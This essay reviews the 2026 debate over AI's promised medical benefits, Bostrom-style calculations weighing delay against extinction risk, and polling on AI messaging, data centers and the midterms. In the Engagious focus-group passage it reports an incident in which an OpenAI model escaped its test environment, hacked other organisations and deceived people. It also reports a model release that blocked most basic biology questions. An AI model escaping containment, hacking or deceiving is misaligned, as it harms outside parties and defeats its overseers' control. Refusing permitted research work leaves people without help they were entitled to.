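Doctors who objected to Amodei's remarks to investors in November 2026 mostly disputed the date, not the idea that AI will help. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, reports that medical experts and drug company executives think AI cannot bypass drug development, trials and approval. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, includes Ricks among the objectors. Marcus himself objects that cancer is many diseases, and he calls a cure for mental illness within a decade "absolute fantasy". Scepticism extended beyond the US and Germany to Spain's medical press, where Redacción Médica's *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026) called the prediction hollow.

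The doctors' case is strong if trials keep their usual length. The economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a successful drug takes about eight years to go from its first human test to approval. At that pace, a drug would have to enter trials by about the end of 2028 to reach patients by late 2036, and ending cancer would take many such drugs. But regulators approve some cancer drugs early based on biomarkers, which could save a few years.

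Anthropic's founders were more careful than Amodei. In the passages Constantin quotes from their letter to investors, they write of "potentially curing" these diseases and set no deadline. They also make the more modest claim that Anthropic's work can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes. That saves time on paperwork, but a trial still takes months or years to show whether a drug works.

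A cure might not end deaths from a disease. Modern drugs cure about 95% of people who take them for hepatitis C, a virus that can cause liver cancer, yet Demsas cites evidence that two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. A person can therefore believe that AI will find cures and still doubt that cancer will soon disappear.

### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, an AI professor, has more reason than most people to hope that Amodei is right. At 20, she learned that she carries a mutation that makes breast, ovarian and other cancers much more likely. Amodei, then a researcher working on early cancer screening, became her mentor. Now 35, she has had her ovaries removed to lower her risk. Carriers of her mutation have a one in four chance of breast cancer by 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk.

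In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, Pierson explains why she nevertheless hopes for delays. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon enough to bet her life on it. Like Piper, she thinks AI does best where it can experiment freely and see the results at once, which nobody can do with cancer patients. She also thinks scientists haven't made full use of the AI they already have, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and software that matches or beats radiologists at reading many kinds of scan.

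Pierson writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if a cure were its only result, but she objects that the other effects are arriving too quickly for society to manage. She cites Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions. This made it less useful than weaker, older models for cancer research, the kind of work that was supposed to justify building it. Within days the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down.

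The title of Pierson's article suggests a bigger sacrifice than she describes. She thinks a cure is unlikely to come soon, so she would be giving up only a small chance of one, while someone who shares Amodei's expectations would be giving up much more. Tristan Harris, interviewing Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology, described a harsh answer from people who want faster development. They speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because progress came too late, and argue that anyone who slows AI down is letting patients die. Pierson can accept a risk for herself, but a slower pace would impose it on other patients too, including some who are already dying.

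Pierson's best reply is that rapid development also puts other people at risk. Neither side can settle the argument by pointing to one patient, so the question becomes how many lives are at stake on each side.

### What a year's delay would cost

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and about 8 billion people are alive. Suppose that superintelligence would end cancer deaths as soon as it arrived, but might also kill everyone. A year's delay would cost 10 million lives. If that year also lowered the chance of extinction by *d*, it would save *d* × 8 billion lives on average. The two sides balance when

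*d* = 10 million / 8 billion = 0.00125

which is 0.125 percentage points. If superintelligence would end all deaths, the delay would cost about 60 million lives and would have to cut the risk by 0.75 points to break even. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below 9.875% when counting only cancer, or below 9.25% when counting all deaths.

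Javorsky's argument implies that a delay would lead to fewer deaths. If specialised tools could prevent half of all cancer deaths in the meantime, a year's delay would lead to only 5 million deaths, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.06 points.

Nick Bostrom, who did much to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, has also made the most detailed case that delaying it is harmful. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery is also dangerous, because the disease will eventually kill the patient, and about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

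Bostrom first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would stop ageing and raise the figure to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it lengthens average remaining life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the promise of very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, building it would lengthen average remaining life only if the risk were below about 33%.

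He then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. In the simplest version, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*) ]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *n* is the rate afterwards. If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is not to wait at all. With a risk of 20% that safety work cuts by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. With a risk of 50%, it gives a little over nine years.

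These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5% a year so that people live another 40 years on average. In today's population, that rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With the real rate of 0.75%, the first example gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, Bostrom's case for hurrying over the next few years depends partly on this simplified death rate.

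For many of the cases he models, Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers could test the real system. He also accepts that a medical breakthrough from more limited AI could justify a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime. If Javorsky's programme worked, it would therefore strengthen the case for waiting, even in Bostrom's model.

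### What the sum leaves out

Extinction would kill children as well as old people, so its victims would lose more years of life on average than people who die of cancer, about 40 compared with roughly 25. Counting years instead of lives therefore lowers the break-even point for cancer from 0.125 to about 0.08 points. But if AI also stopped ageing, an old cancer patient would lose as many future years as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.125.

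Bostrom's 2026 calculation also excludes everyone born later, a question he left for future work. Bostrom (2003) had argued that, for a utilitarian who counts all future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that policymakers may act on the partial answer before anyone completes it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that future generations settle the matter. It argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, intelligent life from Earth could still spread through space, so the loss would fall mainly on the people alive at the time. This argument will persuade only people who think a future full of AI would be about as valuable as one full of people.

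Bostrom's model does not include agency. If people lived for 1,400 years but lost all influence over their societies, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the model would count that as a success unless someone lowered the quality score for such a life. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that people also want to live in a world they understand, and the person who replied agreed that they do. Haggstrom guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

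An average can also obscure who is harmed. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can be read as the share of humanity that dies. His first calculation would then justify building an AI that was certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, even though the average life would be longer.

The largest uncertainty is whether delay lowers the risk at all. Every break-even figure assumes that a year's delay makes AI somewhat safer, but a badly designed pause could fail to improve safety or even reduce it. Bostrom warns that development could move to less careful countries or to the military. Computer hardware could keep improving during a pause, and AI could then advance explosively once the pause ended. A pause that came too early could also leave people unwilling to support a later one. But he accepts that even a failed campaign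 for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

Competition adds to the problem. In Binder's earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A company that made its AI safer might therefore launch sooner, losing some of the safety it had gained.

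## What do the findings mean for people who campaign on AI?

Campaigners need to know whether arguments can change people's opinions of AI, whether they want it sped up, slowed down or taxed. In experiments, warnings have changed opinions more than promises have. The effects are modest, though, and they had disappeared in the one study that questioned people again about two months later.

### Do arguments change opinions?

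The best comparison of hopeful and fearful arguments comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A randomly chosen group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three statements by an imaginary politician. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and the balanced one combined the two. The table shows how much each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with those who read nothing.

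| Statement | Want politicians to intervene on AI and automation | Mention job losses when explaining why | Willing to sign any petition on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | – | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement changed demand for intervention about two and a half times as much as the optimistic one. The statements had the most effect on people who had previously believed the opposite, which is encouraging for campaigners who want to reach beyond their own supporters.

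But the new opinions did not lead to action. Reading a pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Reading an optimistic one made them less willing, mainly because fewer of them chose the pessimistic petition, while the number choosing the optimistic petition did not rise. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again, they found no remaining differences between the groups. Donald Trump had won the US election in the meantime and the German government had fallen, so other news may have weakened the statements' effect. Adverts also have to compete with other news, and they get less attention than the statements did, because participants could not continue until they had answered questions about the statement correctly.

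Some campaigners fear that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, or read none. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect did not recur in the next, larger experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic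 ones.

Longer texts may do more than headlines. In Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society lower and had less faith in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace workers barely changed. The evidence that ratings of AI's effect on society changed was strong (the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change), but that figure doesn't measure how large the change was. The same people were surveyed before and after reading, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. In the main part of the study, 718 other people were randomly assigned to read either descriptions of AI systems that "think" and "make decisions" or the same material without that language. The wording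 made little or no difference, so campaigners who argue over it are probably wasting their time.

None of these experiments compares a promise of cures with a warning about lost agency. The closest evidence comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants rated scripts as they listened, a method called a dial test. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), they did not believe many of the boosters' claims about health, longevity, food production and the economy. Among the warnings, the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which resembles the worry about purpose, scored much better than an earlier claim that AI is making people dumber. But Engagious was looking for the best case for safety rules, and it supplied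 both scripts. It did not randomly assign people to the scripts, and a dial test measures whether people like a message, not whether it changes their minds.

### What the industry can do

The AI industry's main political groups have talked more about growth than about cures. Leading the Future is a super PAC with close ties to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By June 2026 Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million and taken sides in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its offshoot, Build American AI, runs adverts on issues instead of candidates and aims to replace state AI laws with federal regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*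 (2025). Both groups are promoting AI's economic benefits to voters, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026).

Some of the money buys adverts that don't mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advert for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. The advert called him a "MAGA warrior", and its only mention of technology was his support for investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. The omission of AI suggests that the group's strategists did not think the subject would win votes, although interest groups often advertise on whatever subject helps their candidate.

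Company leaders have been less disciplined. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes the leading companies' main message as telling people to get on board or be left behind. Altman dismissed Amodei's warnings about jobs as "fear-based marketing". Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that executives at several of these companies were surprised by how negative opinion was.

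Advertising cures would be easy but would probably achieve little, because 83% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey already called curing diseases a good reason to build AI. It would be harder to convince people that the cures will come, which Engagious's groups doubted, and that they are worth AI's other effects. Nobody has tested whether adverts can persuade people of the second point. Delivering a cure would be more convincing, but the most advanced drug from generative AI only entered its final trials in September 2026.

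Support for Sanders's public fund shows that sharing the gains from AI is popular. People would still distrust a company's voluntary offer to share them, as they distrust its other proposals. Only 9% of Americans think AI companies suggest regulation to protect the public. A fund set up by law, with money the companies could not take back, would be easier to trust.

Companies can also promise that people will stay in control. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The margin of error was 4.2 points. Agree/disagree questions inflate such figures, but fewer than one in ten disagreed with either statement.

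The question did not define "off switch". The term could mean that governments restrict access to the specialised chips AI needs, that a company disables its own model, or that an operator cuts the power to a data center. A company that honestly promises to disable its model might still have no way to stop a stolen copy from running elsewhere.

Voters also prefer rules to promises. The AI Policy Institute, which favours binding rules, had respondents choose between pairs of policies. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, which is close to what the industry's political groups are spending money to achieve. People have reason to doubt a company's promise of human control when its investors fund a campaign against state laws.

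### Data centers and nuclear power

Public hostility hurts the industry most when it stops construction. In 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 48 data center projects worth over $150 billion, according to a CNBC count cited by Axios. A $6 billion project in Missouri fell through after voters voted out half the city council over it. Cancellations reached a record in the first quarter of 2026, according to Heatmap Pro figures reported by Axios. Morgan Stanley analysts described public resistance as an emerging limit on the industry's growth.

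Teslo thinks the industry misunderstands this opposition. Her September essay cites a poll in which Americans were more hostile to building data centers than to building nuclear power plants. She argues that people came to hate nuclear power because they associated it with bombs, explosions and poisoned landscapes, and that these images outweighed its benefits. She thinks data centers are acquiring a similar mythology, and that complaints about water, electricity and noise are "respectable vessels" for a vaguer fear that the machines inside will make people unnecessary. If she is right, companies will not win anyone over by correcting false claims about water.

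Research on nuclear power partly supports her. In studies that the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic concluded that the experts judged risk mostly by deaths per year. The public also cared about whether a danger was new, catastrophic and outside their control, so telling people how few had died did not answer their objection.

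Her account leaves out cost, a practical reason for nuclear power's troubles. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget, and local customers are paying for them through their bills. American support for nuclear power has also recovered, from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025, according to Gallup. Some of the gap between data centers and nuclear plants therefore reflects nuclear power's growing popularity. Someone worried about electricity prices also has a simple reason to prefer the nuclear plant, because it produces power and a data center consumes it.

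The AI Policy Institute ran a better test of whether people mean their complaints. It made voters choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no rules on AI, and 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to follow rules on safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as retraining. None of the rules concerned water or electricity, so a third of the ban's supporters dropped their support without any concession on the usual complaints about data centers. This suggests that they objected to uncontrolled AI as well as to higher bills, though some may have assumed that a regulated data center would be better in other ways too.

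Opposition to distant data centers supports the same conclusion. In the October ABC News poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers anywhere in the country, Political Wire reported, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. Noise and water shortages affect only the neighbours, so they can't explain why people object to a building a thousand miles away. Electricity prices might explain it, because a new data center can raise demand across a whole region.

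Other evidence suggests that people mean what they say. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose sharply between spring and summer 2026, while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise. If people opposed data centers only because they feared AI, the two should have moved together. Opponents also mention electricity costs more than any other complaint, and it is their best-founded one. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The complaint about water is weaker nationally. The laboratory estimated that data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly what the whole country withdraws in an hour and a quarter, though a single site can strain a dry town's supply.

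Each explanation probably holds for different people. A company that pays for its own power supply should win over some opponents, and one that accepts rules on its AI should win over others. The 38% who would ban a data center even with rules may want both, or may oppose one on any terms.

### What groups seeking a slowdown can say

Campaigners against rapid AI development have often led with the risk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that this is a mistake, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to connect with dangers outside their experience. In October 2025 they also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did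 best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction came last.

The test measured which messages people prefer, not whether they change opinions. Its results are compatible with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which extinction headlines raised people's estimate of the danger. People can also accept an argument that does not move them to act. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. A campaign can therefore mention extinction without losing the people who care about jobs, but it should not expect the subject to bring out large numbers of protesters.

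A real event can make the danger easier to believe. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious supported its warnings with quotations from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives. In the second round, it replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, hacked other organisations and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of the incident and many were horrified. Participants no longer dismissed the warnings as scaremongering, though Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the story may not fully explain the difference.

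Nobody has properly tested whether arguments about agency and purpose would work better than arguments about extinction. None of the six themes in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues was loss of control over one's own life, although people in their focus groups often talked about respect and being replaceable. They also tended to see finding new work as their own responsibility and seldom connected the threat to their jobs with politics. An argument about agency could make that connection by presenting job loss as a decision that someone else is making for them.

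Agency could also be too abstract. When Blue Rose Research asked Americans in December 2025 which kind of change they would most like to see, 65% chose changes to basic economic needs, such as health care and grocery prices, and 27% chose changes to the kind of country America is, such as protecting fundamental rights. Campaigners would probably do better to talk about a particular decision, such as an employer replacing a department or a chatbot refusing a benefit claim, than to use the word "agency".

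In her November article, Teslo goes beyond messaging. She sees a case for pausing AI development until people have a clearer idea of how to proceed, but only if the current speed leads directly to the future that Americans reject.

The argument holds only if the public's rejection is firm, and Teslo's main evidence for that is one poll of about 2,000 people who answered short questions about unfamiliar futures. The industry's forecasts also have to be roughly right. Teslo is not sure they are, because she expects political opposition and technical and physical obstacles to slow full automation. If AI leaves most people in work, the unpopular future won't arrive and this case for a pause disappears. A pause also has to produce a better plan, and she says she does not know what the solution is. These doubts do not refute her, because she presents the case as conditional, but a campaign can't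 honestly turn it into the slogan that Americans have voted for a pause.

Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The 58% who would push Blue Rose's button to stop AI advancing look much like the 63% who chose the ban over no regulation. A group that quotes the button result as support for a pause should expect opponents to offer regulation instead, and most of its apparent supporters to accept it.

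Campaigners for a pause can fairly reply that standards may sound sufficient to voters who have not considered how hard it would be to enforce them on a system more capable than its inspectors. But campaigners still have to make that argument, because the polls don't show that the public already agrees with it.

### Jobs, profits and the 2026 midterms

Politicians have more detailed evidence than other campaigners, because they need to know which policies stay popular when opponents argue against them. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes how CSAIP, a US group that works on sharing the economic gains from AI, tested 79 economic policies with Blue Rose. Respondents read a very short argument for a policy and one against it, then had to choose between supporting and opposing it. CSAIP reports net support, the share in favour minus the share against.

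After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents. The top dozen had net support of at least 40 points, which means at least 70% in favour because everyone had to choose a side. Another 36 had net support of 15 to 40 points, or roughly 58% to 70% in favour. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than policies on taxes, income support or ownership. Retraining and compensation for workers whom AI displaces were among the most popular, as were training, apprenticeships and care work paid for by progressive taxes.

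That ranking fits the preference for a guaranteed job over a guaranteed income. It also suggests caution about profit-sharing. The 69% who supported Sanders's public fund had apparently heard no argument against it. CSAIP notes that ownership and tax policies use the least familiar mechanisms, and opponents can more easily raise doubts about an idea that is new to people. A politician who promises jobs first, paid for with a share of the profits, would combine a familiar idea with a less familiar one.

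The evidence on whether AI wins votes is mixed. Battiston and colleagues concluded from their 2024 survey that politicians had good reason to leave the subject alone. Statements about AI from either side pulled people towards the moderate petition and did not mobilise them, so a populist party had little to gain. But Blue Rose Research, which tested political videos up to March 2026, found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The studies measured different things, and the public had become more worried in the meantime.

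AI was still far from being voters' main concern in March 2026, when it ranked 30th of 40 issues in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for the climate campaign America Is All In. Four days before the November elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The title treats this opposition as a sign of how people might vote, but people can strongly oppose something and still vote on the price of food.

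The primary results were mixed. Axios found in May that Leading the Future was having more success among Republicans than among Democrats. After the June primaries, Axios described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced". In July, it judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centers. Jobs and children were also the two strongest themes in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Transformer's analysis of the election results concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign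 groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well. It judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

The groups' records are weak evidence of how well their messages work. A group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, and in a year when Democrats did so well, a group that backed more Republicans would have done badly whatever it said about AI. Local ballot measures on data centers are more informative, because voters decide on the project itself.

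### Popular, persuasive and true

CSAIP says that the most popular policies may not be the best ones, and retraining is an example. A large randomised evaluation of federal job training in the United States, with main results reported in 2017, found little sign that the training raised earnings within two and a half years. Programmes that train people for specific industries with unfilled jobs have done much better, raising earnings by between 14% and 39% in the following year, according to the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues. But those gains depend on the jobs existing. If AI eventually does most work, as many boosters expect, retraining would prepare people for jobs that AI would soon do.

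Popular aims can also conflict. Americans want lower prices and protection from job losses, and Blue Rose advises politicians to treat the cost of living and AI as one problem. ITIF objects that higher productivity lowers prices partly by eliminating some jobs, so protecting every job would mean giving up some of the savings. This is a reasonable objection, but a government could accept the job losses and compensate the workers, as many of the policies in CSAIP's survey do.

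Majority support also doesn't make a policy right. Public opinion can change within a decade, as it did on in vitro fertilisation, and someone who supports a pause only because polls favour it would have to stop supporting one if opinion changed. Teslo's objection that people had no say is stronger than an appeal to majority opinion, and it would hold even if only 40% opposed the change. But it doesn't show that a pause is right, because patients who might die during the delay also deserve a say.

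Persuasive messages can be false. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation" by testing the advert with the unsourced forecast of job losses. The randomised test can be sound even if the forecast is baseless. Opponents of data centers face a similar temptation to exaggerate the centers' water use, which worries many people but is a small part of national use.

Reassuring messages can mislead too. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on language, tested ways of describing AI in interviews, focus groups and survey experiments with 8,255 US adults. Its *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes the survey experiments. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, to say that it is not conscious, and to stress that people design and use it at every stage. In focus groups, participants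 who had feared that AI might take over seemed reassured to hear that it is not conscious, and began to talk about it as something people can control.

The institute aimed to draw attention to bias and wants people to see that they can influence AI, and its advice may be sound for that purpose. But an AI system does not need to be conscious to act against its users' wishes, as the incident that horrified Engagious's participants showed. People who stop fearing AI because it isn't conscious are reassured by a fact that doesn't affect this danger. A company could use the same description, word for word, to calm the public without making its systems any easier to control.
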